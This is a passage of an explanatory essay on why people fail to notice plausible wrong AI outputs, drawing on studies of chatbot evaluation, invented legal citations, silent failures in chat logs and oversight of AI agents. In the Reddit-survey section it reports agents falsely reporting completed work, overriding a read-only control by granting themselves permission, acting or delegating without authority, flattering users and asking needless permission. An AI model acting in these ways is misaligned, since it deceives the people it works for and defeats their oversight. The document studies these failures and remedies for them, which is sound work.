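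The experiment is even weaker evidence about fluency. GPT-5 wrote all the answers, so they were probably about equally smooth, and a long answer takes more effort to read than a short one. The experiment also had no group that answered the questions without help. The test is tricky, and some participants may have approved a wrong conclusion because they would have reached it themselves.

In comments on their judgments, some participants said they had noticed the contradiction. One wrote that "the breakdown seems fine but then there is a switch at the end". After a first look at these comments, Friedman and colleagues think that many others trusted the reasoning and then accepted the conclusion without comparing the two. If so, these participants resemble the space-capsule operators who looked at information without taking it in.

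### Long answers and many references

Oliveira, Zagalo and colleagues (2025), in *Plausibility as Failure*, looked more closely at how people judge a chatbot's answers. They asked ChatGPT, Gemini, DeepSeek and the French chatbot Le Chat 23 questions over three rounds. Three evaluators, who didn't know which chatbot had written which answer, rated the answers on five-point scales at first and reported errors instead in the last round. Two analysts also assessed the answers and compared their assessments with the evaluators'.

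The analysts thought the evaluators took length and the number of references as signs of quality. The evaluators complained about brief answers, even complete ones, and seldom objected to irrelevant material. They often gave good credibility ratings to answers whose references were outdated, off-topic or impossible to open.

One question was about the rights of bus passengers after a delay. Gemini answered in 1,551 words, ChatGPT in 914, DeepSeek in 910 and Le Chat in 386. The analysts thought that the length of Gemini's answer and its many references created an illusion of validity, which the evaluators didn't always question. Le Chat's answer was the shortest but no better, because it was based on the rules for flights.

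The last round included questions about things that didn't exist. When asked what had changed in UNESCO's "Charter on AI Education", Le Chat replied that UNESCO had adopted the charter in May 2025 and described its contents. Gemini correctly said that there was no such charter, but then listed changes anyway. None of the three evaluators reported this, although finding errors was now their only task. Gemini also described the outcomes of an invented summit in Brussels, citing reputable pages on topics such a summit might have covered.

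This study supports only limited conclusions. All three evaluators belonged to the research team, so it describes the habits of three academics in one field. They also disagreed a great deal. For example, one evaluator gave an answer about a travel schedule the lowest mark for relevance, another gave it the middle mark and the third gave it the highest. Nobody varied the wording of an answer while keeping its content the same, so the idea that fluency produced the high marks is the analysts' interpretation.

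The effort of checking may explain at least some of the missed errors. Opening every reference in a 1,551-word answer takes a long time, and Oliveira and colleagues report that the work was demanding and that they cut the number of questions from round to round to lighten it. A long answer with many references may get less checking because it takes more effort to check, by the same rule that applied to the spreadsheet. An evaluator could find such an answer tiresome to read and still let it pass.

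A better test would give people the same answer in different words. Oliveira and colleagues cite 2025 research along these lines by Mark Steyvers and others. Phrases such as "I am sure" made people trust a chatbot's answers more, and so did greater length, whatever the quality of the answer. The incomplete explanations in the programmers' study similarly raised confidence.

These results concern trust, and they don't fit neatly with the results on catching errors. Friedman and colleagues found that people caught the fewest errors in short answers. If longer answers simply won more trust, people should have caught the most errors in short ones. The evidence that presentation affects confidence is reasonably good, but it is much less clear whether presentation changes how much people check, and hardly any of these studies recorded checking.

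### Invented citations in court

It is odd to judge a reference by its appearance, because its purpose is to let the reader look up the source. This is especially true of legal citations. An American lawyer citing an earlier decision gives the parties' names, the volume and page where the decision appears, the court and the year. Anyone with access to a legal database can check within a few minutes whether the decision exists. Even so, lawyers have submitted court filings that cite decisions invented by chatbots.

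Damien Charlotin, a legal researcher in Paris, keeps a public database of court decisions that deal with invented material of this kind. It had passed 500 entries by the end of 2025. It includes only cases that came to a judge's attention, so it doesn't count invented citations that lawyers removed before filing or that nobody has noticed yet.

*Mata v. Avianca*, a case in a federal court in New York, made the problem famous. Roberto Mata sued the airline Avianca, saying a metal serving cart had injured his knee on a flight. Avianca asked the court to dismiss the claim because he had sued too late. One of Mata's lawyers, Steven Schwartz, used ChatGPT to look for decisions that would help the case. A colleague, Peter LoDuca, signed the resulting document without checking the citations and filed it on 1 March 2023.

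Two weeks later, Avianca's lawyers told the court that they couldn't find most of the decisions and that the few they had found didn't support the argument. The judge, Kevin Castel, couldn't find the missing decisions either and ordered Mata's lawyers to produce copies. On 25 April, they filed what they said were the decisions or parts of them, but ChatGPT had written those as well. In June, Castel fined the two lawyers and their firm $5,000, mainly because they had stood by the decisions after others had questioned them.

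Schwartz had done some checking. He had asked ChatGPT whether one of the decisions, *Varghese v. China Southern Airlines*, was real, and ChatGPT had replied that it was and that he could find it in the main legal databases. This was not an independent check, because ChatGPT had also supplied the case. He had also looked for *Varghese* himself and failed to find it. He testified that he had thought it might be unpublished or hard to obtain, and that it had never occurred to him that ChatGPT could have made it up.

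Schwartz's failed search was fairly strong evidence that something was wrong, but his excuse for it wasn't absurd, because his firm's database covered only some federal decisions. The second officer of the *Royal Majesty* had explained away a missing buoy in much the same way.

Fluency partly explains why plausible wrong outputs are overlooked. The citation for *Varghese*, a case ChatGPT invented, had a proper name, volume, page, court and year, and a missing page number might have made the lawyer who cited it suspicious. But the full text that ChatGPT produced was unconvincing. Judge Castel called its legal analysis "gibberish", and its account of who was suing whom contradicted itself. A lawyer who read it with any care would have noticed, so its fluency can only have fooled someone who was already not reading closely.

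Avianca's lawyers read the same citations in the same confident prose, but they weren't fooled, because their task was different. They had to find each decision to answer it, and they had every reason to hope it was weaker than Mata's side claimed. Access to better databases also helped.

Time pressure does not explain this case well. It might account for the first filing, but Mata's lawyers filed the invented texts nearly six weeks after the airline objected, and a trip to a law library would have taken an afternoon.

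The explanation that fits best is that Schwartz expected ChatGPT's citations to be reliable. Suppose that looking them all up would have taken half an hour, at an invented rate of $300 an hour. With a $5,000 fine at stake, that $150 cost was justified if the chance of finding a fake was more than 3%. Counting the possible damage to a client or a reputation would lower that threshold. But Schwartz put the chance at zero, so he had no reason to spend even a minute checking. He seems to have thought of ChatGPT as a search engine, which might return an unhelpful decision but not a nonexistent one.

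Newspapers around the world reported the case, so lawyers who file invented citations now have less of an excuse. They may be judging the risk of a single citation instead of the risk of the whole document. Suppose a tool invents 2% of its citations, independently of each other, and a lawyer has looked up a few dozen and found them all real. She is right to think that the next one is very probably fine. But the other side has to find only one invented citation, and if she files a document with 20 unchecked citations, there is a 33% chance that at least one is invented.

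## How often chatbot users react to a wrong answer

Charlotin's database includes an invented citation only if a judge has learned of it. A record of ordinary conversations also contains wrong answers that nobody complained about, and the users weren't taking a test. But someone still has to find those answers, and the record can't show whether a user noticed an error but typed nothing about it.

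### 100,000 conversations with ChatGPT

*Invisible Failures in Human-AI Interactions* (Potts and Sudhof, 2026) analysed 100,000 English conversations from 2023 and 2024. They came from WildChat, a public collection of chats by people who got free access to ChatGPT in exchange for letting researchers publish what they wrote, without their names. Potts and Sudhof counted 62,557 of the conversations as failures. In 79% of the failures, the user gave no overt sign that anything was wrong. In 12%, the user did give a sign, for example by correcting the chatbot or repeating the request. In the other 9%, the user reacted to one problem but not to another.

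Language models labelled the conversations in two stages. First, three models (two versions of Claude and one of GPT) separately tagged each conversation with signals such as a factual error or a correction by the user. One of the Claude models then used these signals to label whether the conversation contained a failure, whether the user had reacted, and which of several patterns a silent failure fitted. Off-target or inadequate answers could also count as failures, so the total can include answers that weren't false.

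The most common pattern was the "walkaway", in which the user stops writing with her problem unsolved. For example, someone might ask how to fix a dripping tap, get general advice about plumbers and close the window. In a "silent mismatch", the chatbot answers a different question, but plausibly enough that nobody objects. Le Chat's answer about bus passengers, which used the rules for flights, would be an example if the user accepted it. In a "confidence trap", the chatbot gives wrong information with unwarranted certainty and the user believes it, as Schwartz did when ChatGPT assured him that *Varghese* was a real case.

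Potts and Sudhof used kappa to measure how well labellers agreed. Kappa is 0 if they agree no more often than by chance and 1 if they always agree. For the type of failure, kappa was 0.84 when labellers saw only the signals, 0.62 when they saw only the conversation and 0.77 when they saw both. For the walkaway, the most common pattern, it fell from 0.81 with the signals to 0.16 with the conversation alone, so labellers could hardly agree on it by reading what people wrote. A shared list of signals makes labels more consistent but not more accurate.

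Agreement was also higher on whether the user corrected the chatbot (kappa 0.70) than on whether the chatbot made a factual error (kappa 0.49). Visible failures are therefore identified more reliably than silent ones, which depend entirely on a model's rating of the answer.

For an earlier version of the paper, when a single model produced the labels, Potts and Sudhof each read 100 conversations to check them. They were satisfied with the labels and remarked that the model caught problems they tended to overlook. But this was a weak check, because they read each conversation alongside the model's analysis. Some of their agreement could have come from following that analysis, as Skitka's students followed their aid.

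That version counted 18% of 168,563 conversations as failures, compared with 63% in the current one. Both samples came from WildChat, so the labelling presumably explains most of the difference. The silent share hardly changed (78% and 79%), which makes it more credible than any estimate of how often ChatGPT failed.

### What a silent user may have noticed

The paper uses "invisible" in two senses. In its introduction, an invisible failure is one where the user gave no overt sign of a problem. The instructions for the labelling model describe a user who "did not catch it or react to it" and leaves with a false sense of success. A transcript usually can't show whether a user who didn't react had noticed the failure.

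In about 63% of the conversations, the user sent one message, got an answer and wrote nothing more. A failure in one of these single-turn conversations is silent almost by definition, because the user would have had to send another message to react. When Potts and Sudhof looked only at longer conversations, the silent share of failures fell to 50%. If every single-turn failure was silent, these percentages imply the following breakdown of 100 failed conversations.

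| | No reaction | Some reaction | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single turn | 58 | 0 | 58 |
| Longer | 21 | 21 | 42 |
| Total | 79 | 21 | 100 |

Nearly three-quarters of the silent failures (58 of 79) would therefore come from people who never wrote a second message. Some of them believed a wrong answer. Others may have seen that the answer was useless and looked elsewhere or corrected it themselves. Complaining to a chatbot is worth the effort only if the user expects a better answer next time. A subpostmaster with a false shortfall had a much stronger reason to complain, because she might have to pay it.

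The 50% for longer conversations isn't the true rate of noticing either. People often write again because something is wrong, so longer conversations probably overrepresent users who noticed. As a rough comparison, *Naturally Occurring Feedback is Common, Extractable and Useful* (2024) found user feedback in 485 of the first 1,000 longer WildChat conversations, whether or not the answers had failed. Negative feedback can also have causes other than a bad answer. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (2025) considers two, badly written requests and model refusals.

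Some users could judge an answer only outside the conversation. *A paradox of AI fluency* (Potts and Sudhof, 2026) examined about 27,000 WildChat conversations and found that 4,335 used versions of one prompt that went viral in 2023. The prompt made ChatGPT write instructions for Midjourney, an image generator. These conversations all date from before October 2024 and make up about a quarter of the sample up to then. The study of 100,000 conversations covers much of the same period, so it presumably contains many of them too. A user would normally paste the instructions into Midjourney, and if the picture disappointed her, the transcript wouldn't show it.

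If the labels are right, users noticed something wrong in at least 21% of the failed conversations, but the true figure could be far higher. The 21% can't be compared with the 39% of silent defects that programmers fixed in Dissanayake's experiment, because the researchers there could see who had found the defect.

The 79% figure is much better evidence about complaints. A company that looked only for complaints and corrections would find about a fifth of the failed conversations. Labeling errors would have to be very common to change this conclusion. Even if half of the silent failures were actually good answers, silent failures would still make up 65% of the remaining failures.

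Potts and Sudhof have a commercial interest in that conclusion. Both work at Bigspin AI, and Potts is also at Stanford. In *llms.txt* (2026), a description of the company written for AI systems, Bigspin AI advertises its ability to detect "conversation failures that standard monitoring misses". However, Potts and Sudhof have published their code and data, so other researchers can check the labels.

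### Newer models and more active users

The models in WildChat are now old, so Potts and Sudhof had four newer models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, answer 2,000 of its single-turn requests. The original answers had failed 41.7% of the time. Each newer model failed less than 10% of the time, and the labelling model again classed most of the failures as invisible.

The fall in failures is good news, though Opus 4.6 was also the final labeller and so labelled some of its own answers. The finding that most failures stayed invisible means very little, because no user saw the new answers or could react to them. The re-run therefore can't show whether people today are better or worse at noticing a chatbot's errors.

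Not every problem became rarer. Some of the original answers drifted off topic and none of Claude Sonnet 4.6's did, but the share tagged as giving more than the user asked for rose from 17% to 28%. Extra material gives the user more to check, which may matter even if the answer to her question is right.

In *A paradox of AI fluency*, Potts and Sudhof compare users by their skill with AI, which a language model rated from each conversation. In the main analysis, which leaves out the Midjourney conversations, 64% of the most skilled users' conversations had at least one failure, compared with 24% of the least skilled users'. But 59% of the most skilled users' failures were visible, compared with 12% of the least skilled users'.

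Skilled users may be better at catching errors, but the comparison with less skilled users is partly circular. The model rated users as skilled for behaviour such as questioning answers and asking for improvements, which also makes failures visible. A user who noticed every error but never complained would look unskilled. The skilled users also attempted harder tasks (average complexity 3.1 out of 5, compared with 1.5), which probably explains some of their extra failures.

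Users' reactions also varied with the subject of the conversation. In the main study, visible failures were most strongly associated with software development. Potts and Sudhof suggest that many users in software conversations are experts who will tell a chatbot it is wrong. But programmers can also run the code and see it crash, which may explain part of the difference. Creative writing, where there is nothing to run, was more closely associated with silent mismatches.

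### Failures that nobody reports

Users can report only the failures they noticed, so asking them doesn't fully make up for what transcripts leave out. In *Babysitting AI Agents*, Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026) collected 163,487 Reddit posts about AI agents, systems that carry out tasks for users. They used a language model to find 4,367 posts that described a failure, and sorted the failures into 23 types. They were interested in how agents behaved, so they left out cases in which an agent wasn't good enough to do the task.

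The most common type, at 15.4% of the 6,623 reported failures, was an agent continuing to run without making progress. Agents ignoring an explicit instruction came second, at 13.0%, and agents misreporting what they had done accounted for 10.3%. One user found that an agent had left one of 15 files unchanged although it had reported otherwise.

Mittal and colleagues then surveyed 73 experienced users of agents. Each user read a short scenario for each of five types of failure and said whether they had experienced that type. They also rated how serious it was and how easy it was to notice, from 1 to 5. Across the 23 types, the correlation between average severity and average noticeability was −0.61, so users generally rated more serious types of failure as harder to notice.

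The type with the highest severity rating that Mittal and colleagues report, 4.24, was an agent getting around a security control. In one scenario, a user told an agent that a file was read-only. The agent agreed to suggest a change instead, then gave itself permission to edit the file and overwrote it. Other failures that users considered both severe and hard to notice were:

- taking an important action without asking
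- passing work to other agents without authority
- misreporting what the agent had done

The types of problem with the lowest severity ratings were an agent misdescribing its own tools (1.83), asking for unnecessary permission (1.93) and stopping before finishing the task (2.35). An agent that keeps asking for permission is a nuisance, but users can see the problem without searching for it.

These ratings measure what people expect, and only 187 of the 365 came from people who had experienced the failure. Those people rated failures as less serious and easier to notice than did people who could only imagine them. This could create some of the negative correlation, because unfamiliar types would get both a higher severity rating and a lower noticeability rating. But it probably explains little of the difference in severity between types, because people who had experienced a failure rated it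 only about 0.6 points less serious than people who found it plausible, while the highest and lowest averages given here are 2.4 points apart.

Users also reported experiencing the more noticeable types of failure more often, with a correlation of 0.46. For example, 13 of 16 people had encountered an agent that was excessively apologetic or flattering, but only 5 of 17 had encountered one that got around a security control. The second kind of failure may be rarer, but it may also have happened to some of the other 12 without their knowing. The survey data are consistent with both explanations.

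The number of reports depends on how often a failure happens, how often users notice it, and how often they report it once they notice. In an invented example, an agent asks for unnecessary permission 1,000 times and gets around a security control 1,000 times. Users notice 95% of the unnecessary requests and report 2% of those, which gives 19 reports. They notice only 10% of the security failures but report 10% of those, because they are more alarming, which gives 10 reports. The unnecessary requests look nearly twice as common, although both failures happened equally often.

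Counts like these can also mislead people about whether a system is improving. If a new display let users notice half of the security failures, reports would rise from 10 to 50. The agent would seem five times worse, even though only detection had improved.

Even failures that people have noticed may not appear in reports. Before showing participants any scenarios, Mittal and colleagues asked them to recall a chatbot failure they had experienced. Only 36 of the 73 described a specific one that fitted the definition, and their answers covered 14 of the 23 types. Nobody mentioned excessive flattery, although most of the people who later read about it said they had experienced it. How often a type came up on Reddit was also almost unrelated to how many participants had experienced it (a correlation of 0.03). Reports can show what kinds of failure exist, but they don't reliably show how common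 each one is.

### Novices making charts

Researchers can check the outputs themselves instead of depending on users' reports. In *Vibe Visualizing*, Lee, Ward and colleagues (2026) did this with 20 people with no training in making charts. Each used ChatGPT for three tasks with data about films or cars, such as showing an investor which film genres did best. Three researchers with experience in chart design then examined all 60 sessions.

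ChatGPT produced 178 charts. The researchers judged 22 unusable and another 20 of little use. ChatGPT didn't identify any of these 42 as defective, though in 30 cases it suggested a possible improvement. The participants were fairly satisfied on average (3.93 out of 5) and fairly confident (3.73).

Participants mostly responded when something looked wrong, and they seldom checked the data behind a chart. Lee and colleagues found only three attempts to check it in the 60 sessions, mostly questions to ChatGPT about its calculations. Several participants were sceptical of ChatGPT's output, and one said it could get both small and fairly big things wrong, so general distrust wasn't enough to make people check.

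Two participants had line charts of film budgets and earnings over time with almost identical designs, but the trends went in opposite directions because ChatGPT had used the average for each year in one chart and the total in the other. Neither chart looked defective, and each participant saw only one of them, so they would have had to ask how ChatGPT had combined the films to find the problem.

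Participants also wrote down what they had learned from the charts. Eleven of these statements were false, and ten of those came from charts with design problems. The participants had reached these conclusions themselves rather than copying them from ChatGPT. If a user made the same mistake and closed the window, an ordinary chat log would show no sign of it.

The sample was small, and nobody had money at stake. The participants also lacked knowledge that would have helped them judge a chart, so the study is weak evidence about professional analysts. But it does show that people can notice a problem and still fail to fix it. When participants saw that a chart was too cluttered and tried to improve it, 11 of their 16 attempts failed. One participant asked for a single adjustment to make a chart easier to read and said the change "completely wrecked the entire chart".

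## Measures that make wrong outputs easier to notice

Several of the novices who made charts distrusted ChatGPT but still rarely checked its data. Chi B. Vu, who co-wrote a study of how people verify AI output, told Scientific American that "awareness alone isn't enough", because competing pressures and trust in the tool override it. Most measures that engineers and psychologists have tested therefore change what people see or do rather than their general attitude.

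### Programs that stop on a wrong value

Sometimes a check can turn a plausible wrong output into an explicit failure signal. In the spreadsheet of four people's hours, SUM skipped the entry that Excel treated as text and returned 63 instead of 84. Excel's COUNT function counts the cells that hold numbers, and COUNTA counts the cells that hold anything at all, so the user could write:

`=IF(COUNT(B2:B5)=COUNTA(B2:B5), SUM(B2:B5), NA())`

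Excel then compares 3 with 4 and shows the error #N/A instead of the total. This works even on Hurst's version, where the text cell looks exactly like a number.

Suppose four cells should each hold 21 hours, but somebody types 12 in one of them. A check that all four cells hold numbers would pass, and the total would be 75 instead of 84. A range check that accepts anything from 0 to 60 hours would also pass. Comparing the total with a separate record of 84 hours would catch this error, but it wouldn't catch nine hours credited to the wrong person, because the total would still be 84.

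Gray (1985), in *Why Do Computers Stop and What Can Be Done About It?*, applied the idea to whole systems. He worked for Tandem Computers, whose customers needed their machines to keep running. He called a module "fail-fast" if, like a fail-stop processor, it either works properly or stops. A fail-fast program routinely checks its inputs, intermediate results, outputs and data structures, so it detects faults soon after they occur. If it finds an error, it signals a failure and stops.

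A program that halts at every inconsistency gives up some availability to gain reliability. Gray defines reliability as not doing the wrong thing and availability as doing the right thing on time. On a conventional system of the time, a simple fault could lead to a 90-minute outage. To limit such outages, Tandem gave each process a partner that took over and retried the operation. Gray thought this usually worked because most faults that survive testing depend on rare conditions, such as a coincidence of timing, which have passed by the second attempt. In the error logs he examined, only one of 132 software faults recurred on the retry.

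Those logs could include only faults that a process had detected. A wrong formula is logged only if somebody has written a check that it fails. Retrying can fix a crash but not a wrong formula, which gives the same wrong total every time, so a person usually has to correct silent defects of this kind.

Stopping on an error is also safe only when the task can be interrupted. An invoice can be delayed until the user finds the bad cell, but when the autopilot of flight 447 disconnected because its speed readings disagreed, two pilots had to take over at 35,000 feet and improvise.

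Somebody also has to think of the check, and most of the programmers in Dissanayake's experiment failed to do so. An assistant can suggest tests. *TiCoder*, the system in *LLM-Based Test-Driven Interactive Code Generation* (2024), generates tests alongside the code, and participants who used it reported significantly less mental load when they judged the code. The researchers suggest that the tests gave people something concrete to reason about and left them fewer code suggestions to evaluate. Tests that make code easier to judge can still be wrong, and Kaufman and Murali found that programmers accepted about half of the wrong assertions they saw.

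### Systems that report doubt

A system that displays its confidence can mark an output as doubtful and still deliver it. The value of this depends on how well the marks match the wrong outputs. For example, the hypothetical system that gives 200 wrong outputs in 10,000 might mark 1,000 outputs as doubtful, including 120 of the wrong ones.

| | Outputs | Wrong | Chance of error | Loss at which a check pays |
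|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marked as doubtful | 1,000 | 120 | 12% | about 210 minutes |
| Not marked | 9,000 | 80 | 0.9% | about 2,800 minutes |

The last column assumes the same check as before, which takes ten minutes and finds 40% of errors. The display helps the user decide where to spend her time, but it also gives her a good reason to stop looking at the other 9,000 outputs, where 80 errors remain.

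*Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2026) reports an online fact-checking experiment in which participants put in less effort when they saw a confident AI prediction. They also gave the predictions too little weight, partly because they overrated their own evidence. So a confidence display can reduce checking even among people who don't trust the system enough.

Language models can express doubt in words. In *"I'm Not Sure, But..."*, Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024) had 404 people answer medical questions with help from a fictional AI search engine. When its answers expressed doubt in the first person, people had less confidence in the system, agreed with it less often and got more questions right. They apparently did better because they followed fewer wrong answers, though they still followed some. Impersonal phrases such as "It's not clear, but" had a weaker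 effect that was not statistically significant.

A chatbot's usual wording may have little to do with how likely it is to be right. In 2025 research by Steyvers and others, adjusting the wording of explanations to match the model's internal confidence helped people tell right answers from wrong ones. This is a better remedy than expressing doubt about every answer. A general notice that the chatbot can make mistakes doesn't help users judge a particular answer, and users may learn to ignore constant hedging, as Therac-25 operators did with the machine's frequent error messages.

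A system could also decline to answer when it is uncertain, so that users see a refusal instead of an output that might be wrong. *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (2026) proposes that this would help people who consider themselves experts, because they would have less advice to weigh. People with less expertise would still have to make the decision, and would also have to work out why the system had refused.

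Displaying a system's confidence does not help users notice errors made with high confidence. When Schwartz received ChatGPT's false answer that *Varghese* was a real case, a confidence display might well have made him trust it more.

### Training that includes failures

Participants in Parasuraman's study caught more of the faults that the monitor missed when its reliability varied. It would not be sensible to make a monitor less reliable just to keep its operator alert, but training can expose operators to failures instead.

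Bahner, Hüper and Manzey (2008), in *Misuse of automated decision aids*, tested whether people check an automated aid more thoroughly after seeing it fail. In their study, 24 people supervised a simulated process with an aid that diagnosed faults. All of them learned that the aid could be wrong, but only some saw wrong diagnoses during training. The researchers then recorded how many of the relevant readings each person opened before accepting a diagnosis. Those who had seen wrong diagnoses checked significantly more readings, but still not all the ones they needed. The people who followed a wrong diagnosis tended to be those who had checked least.

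Both groups had been warned that the system could fail, so seeing it fail evidently has more effect than being told it can. The training must also include the kind of failure people need to notice, because in Bahner's other experiment, people who had experienced missed alarms became no more careful about wrong diagnoses.

It is less clear how long the benefit lasts. The extra care that programmers took after a visible failure may have lasted for only one task, and the months of correct outputs that follow a yearly simulator session may weaken its effect. An employer could repeat the training, which would take people away from their work, or insert the failures into the work itself.

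### Planted test items in baggage screening

Many airports use a technique called threat image projection, which inserts a picture of a gun, knife or bomb into the X-ray image of a real passenger's bag. The machine immediately shows the screener that the threat was simulated and whether she caught it. A screener who might otherwise work for years without seeing a bomb now sees simulated threats regularly.

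People miss more targets when targets are rare. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (2005), Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner had volunteers search cluttered pictures for tools. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half of the pictures contained one, but 30% when only one picture in a hundred did. A person who reviews an assistant that is right 99% of the time is in much the same position as the volunteers looking for rare tools, but has a harder task because a wrong total is harder to recognise than a tool.

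*Low target prevalence is a stubborn source of errors in visual search tasks* (Wolfe and colleagues, 2007) suggests why planted items might help. In its experiments, brief practice periods with many targets and full feedback kept people's performance up during later stretches when targets were rare and they had no feedback. The researchers attribute the original effect to a change in how much evidence people want before they report a target, rather than a loss of the ability to see one. If the researchers are right, planted items will also lead screeners to open more harmless bags, because they will report targets more readily.

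The test images can also become too familiar. A screener who has learned the machine's gun images may score highly on the test but be worse at finding a weapon she has never seen.

### Estimating the errors that reviewers missed

Planted errors also let an organisation estimate how many real ones its reviewers have missed, a method programmers call error seeding. Suppose a firm plants 20 errors in a long AI-written document, and its reviewers find 8 of them along with 6 real errors.

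- The reviewers caught 8 of the 20 planted errors, or 40%.
- If they caught real errors at the same rate, the document had 6 / 0.40 = 15 real errors.
- They have found 6 of these, so 9 remain.

Without the planted errors, the firm would know only that its reviewers had found 6 problems, and could not tell whether any remained.

However, twenty planted errors give only a rough catch rate. The 95% confidence interval for 8 out of 20 is about 19% to 64%, so the document could have had between 9 and 31 real errors even if the method's main assumption holds.

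Using planted errors to measure how well reviewers catch real ones assumes that both are equally easy to find. This is often false for plausible errors, because the person who plants an error has to know that it is one. She therefore tends to change a digit, reverse a date or delete a "not". Real errors can come from a mistaken belief that she and the reviewers share. Someone who thinks that SUM adds everything in its range won't plant a number stored as text, because she doesn't know that SUM would skip it. Real errors have also already got past the document's author and any automatic checks, while planted ones are usually added after those checks.

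Dissanayake's experiment gives an idea of how far off the estimate could be. Participants fixed 75% of the silent defects in the billing task and about 8% of those in the class times task. If reviewers caught planted errors at the billing rate and real ones at the class times rate, and found 6 real errors, the firm would estimate 6 / 0.75 = 8 real errors and conclude that 2 were left. The true total would be about 72, with about 66 left.

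A firm can reduce this problem by planting copies of real errors that it discovered late, such as a refund that an earlier program ignored. Somebody eventually noticed even those errors, so it is safer to treat the estimate as a minimum. The planted errors also take up reviewers' time, and someone must list them and remove every one before the document goes out.

### Deciding before seeing the advice

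If a person works out her own answer before seeing the machine's, she can notice a wrong output because it differs from hers. Psychologists call this sort of procedure cognitive forcing, because it makes people think when they might otherwise accept the machine's answer.

*To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca et al., 2021) tested three ways of presenting an AI's suggestions with 199 participants, who chose lower-carbohydrate replacements for ingredients in meals. Some participants decided before they saw the AI's suggestion and could then change their minds. Others had to wait for it, or saw it only if they asked. Taken together, these methods significantly reduced over-reliance compared with showing the suggestion alongside a simple explanation.

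However, participants gave the lowest ratings to the designs that reduced over-reliance most, so a company that chose its interface by customer satisfaction would tend to drop the most effective ones. The designs mainly helped people with a high "need for cognition", which roughly means that they enjoy effortful thinking.

De Jong and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making*, tried deliberately incomplete explanations that users had to complete themselves, and report that these too reduced over-reliance. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of how researchers measure reliance, also finds positive effects from cognitive forcing and from making people deliberate.

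A user who reaches her own answer before seeing the machine's has to do the work she wanted the machine to do. That is reasonable for a radiologist who can form an opinion of a mammogram in a minute or so, but it makes little sense for someone who asked for a 600-line program. It also can't help a person who is unable to reach an answer on her own.

Some apparent safeguards achieve little or even backfire. *Usable Is Not Enough* (2026) describes a system for reviewing scientific literature that requires a researcher to approve the AI's work at each stage. After a short session with it, 22 of 63 participants (34.9%) said they would accept its summaries and reports without further checking. These were stated intentions rather than observed behaviour, but they show that requiring people to approve work doesn't ensure that they check it.

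In *Bias in the Loop* (2025), a randomised experiment with 2,784 participants, people who had to correct any AI error they flagged engaged less with the task and accepted more wrong suggestions than those who didn't. The requirement gives reviewers extra work when they flag an error, which they can avoid by approving the output. Having someone else correct flagged errors might avoid this, though it would take up that person's time.

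### Independent second sources

A person who can't work out the answer may be able to get it from another source. Suppose two sources are each wrong in 200 cases out of 10,000. If their errors are independent, both will be wrong in only about 4 cases. If half of each source's errors come from data they share, both will be wrong in about 100 cases, and they will often agree on the wrong value.

The position alarm on the *Royal Majesty* failed because the two estimates it compared shared a compass and a speed log.

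Lee and colleagues recommend that chart-making systems show a chart beside summary values calculated directly from the source data, or beside a second chart produced by a separate analysis. People then see the comparison even if they would never have asked for it. When the researchers compared other chatbots' charts, they found that Claude placed summary statistics next to its charts, which made discrepancies easier to see.

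Summary values can help reveal errors in a chart only if they come from a separate calculation. An AI system that checks its own chart may repeat the reasoning that produced the error. Even with separate calculations, the chart and the summary values would both be wrong if the file of film earnings was wrong.

A second source also reveals errors only if someone compares it with the first. The ship, for example, had a working Loran-C receiver throughout. Where a machine can compare the sources continuously and raise an explicit signal when they disagree, people don't have to remember to check.

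### Better summaries of an agent's work

An AI agent that uses websites for someone may take dozens of steps before it gives an answer. Developers usually supply a "trace", a record of the steps, so that the user can check them. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of whether people can find errors in a trace. Each study used Magentic-UI, an agent that operates a web browser, and had 12 participants, all employees of a large technology company.

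In one task, participants asked an agent how much a family would save by buying annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium. Ten of the 12 finished with a wrong answer. For six participants, the agent couldn't find the youth price and estimated it, and only three of them noticed. Another participant, who ordered a pizza, read in the record that the agent had added three items to the basket and believed it, although the basket contained two.

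The researchers then tried three kinds of summary: a flowchart of the agent's steps, a short text with links to screenshots, and a "specification" that listed the requirements a correct answer had to meet and the assumptions the agent had made. Participants recognized wrong answers 39% of the time with the flowchart, 52% with the linked text and 65% with the specification. People who accepted a wrong answer often said that the agent's process had seemed reasonable. A flowchart mainly shows the agent's plan, which can be sensible even when the agent executed a step badly.

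Each kind of summary was tested on different tasks, so the percentages may partly reflect how hard the tasks were. For the last study, the researchers built the specification into a new interface, linked it to the full record and tested it more carefully against the ordinary one. Each participant judged four answers with each interface, and half the answers were wrong.

| | Ordinary interface | New interface |
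|---|---|---|
| Correct judgments | 72.9% | 77.1% |
| Average time when participants caught an error | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
| Average confidence when they missed one (1 to 7) | 3.64 | 4.82 |

The small rise in accuracy was from 35 correct judgments out of 48 to 37. The detailed results imply that participants caught 13 of the 24 wrong answers with either interface, and that the two extra correct judgments came from accepting more of the right answers. So the new interface helped people catch errors about 15% faster but didn't help them catch more, and they felt surer about the ones they missed.

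Twelve participants are too few to establish the size of these effects, and the confidence interval for accuracy includes both a moderate harm and a large benefit. Participants could also use the web freely, and many simply did the task themselves, which may have hidden a difference between the interfaces. The way the requirements were marked could explain the false confidence. The researchers marked them by hand from the agent's own record, so if the record wrongly showed that the agent had met a requirement, the interface displayed a green tick. The participant then had a tidier version of the same evidence, much like the officers who plotted GPS positions on a paper chart.

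The list of assumptions seems more promising because it contained things the participant could judge for herself. Someone who lives in Washington State knows it's wrong to assume she doesn't, and she can find that error without reading the whole record. Some participants also liked seeing what the agent had failed to find, which a record of successful steps leaves out.

### The fatigue that checking causes

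Almost all of these measures require people to do more checking. In *When Help Hurts*, Fan, Liu and colleagues (2026) tried to measure how much effort this takes. Sixty participants did three Python tasks, some with an AI assistant and some without. The assistant's interface was inline suggestions, a chat or a structured form, always with the same underlying model. The study's index of "verification load" combined several signs of checking and repair: failed runs, the time before the code first compiled, rewriting, pauses, and switches between activities.

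The assistant reduced workload, saved time and improved the code, but stress and fatigue rose from task to task, and the verification load explained part of the rise. Someone who measured only the first task, or only speed, would have missed this increase. The tasks were short and nearly all the work took place in one session, so the experiment can't show how a month of such work affects people.

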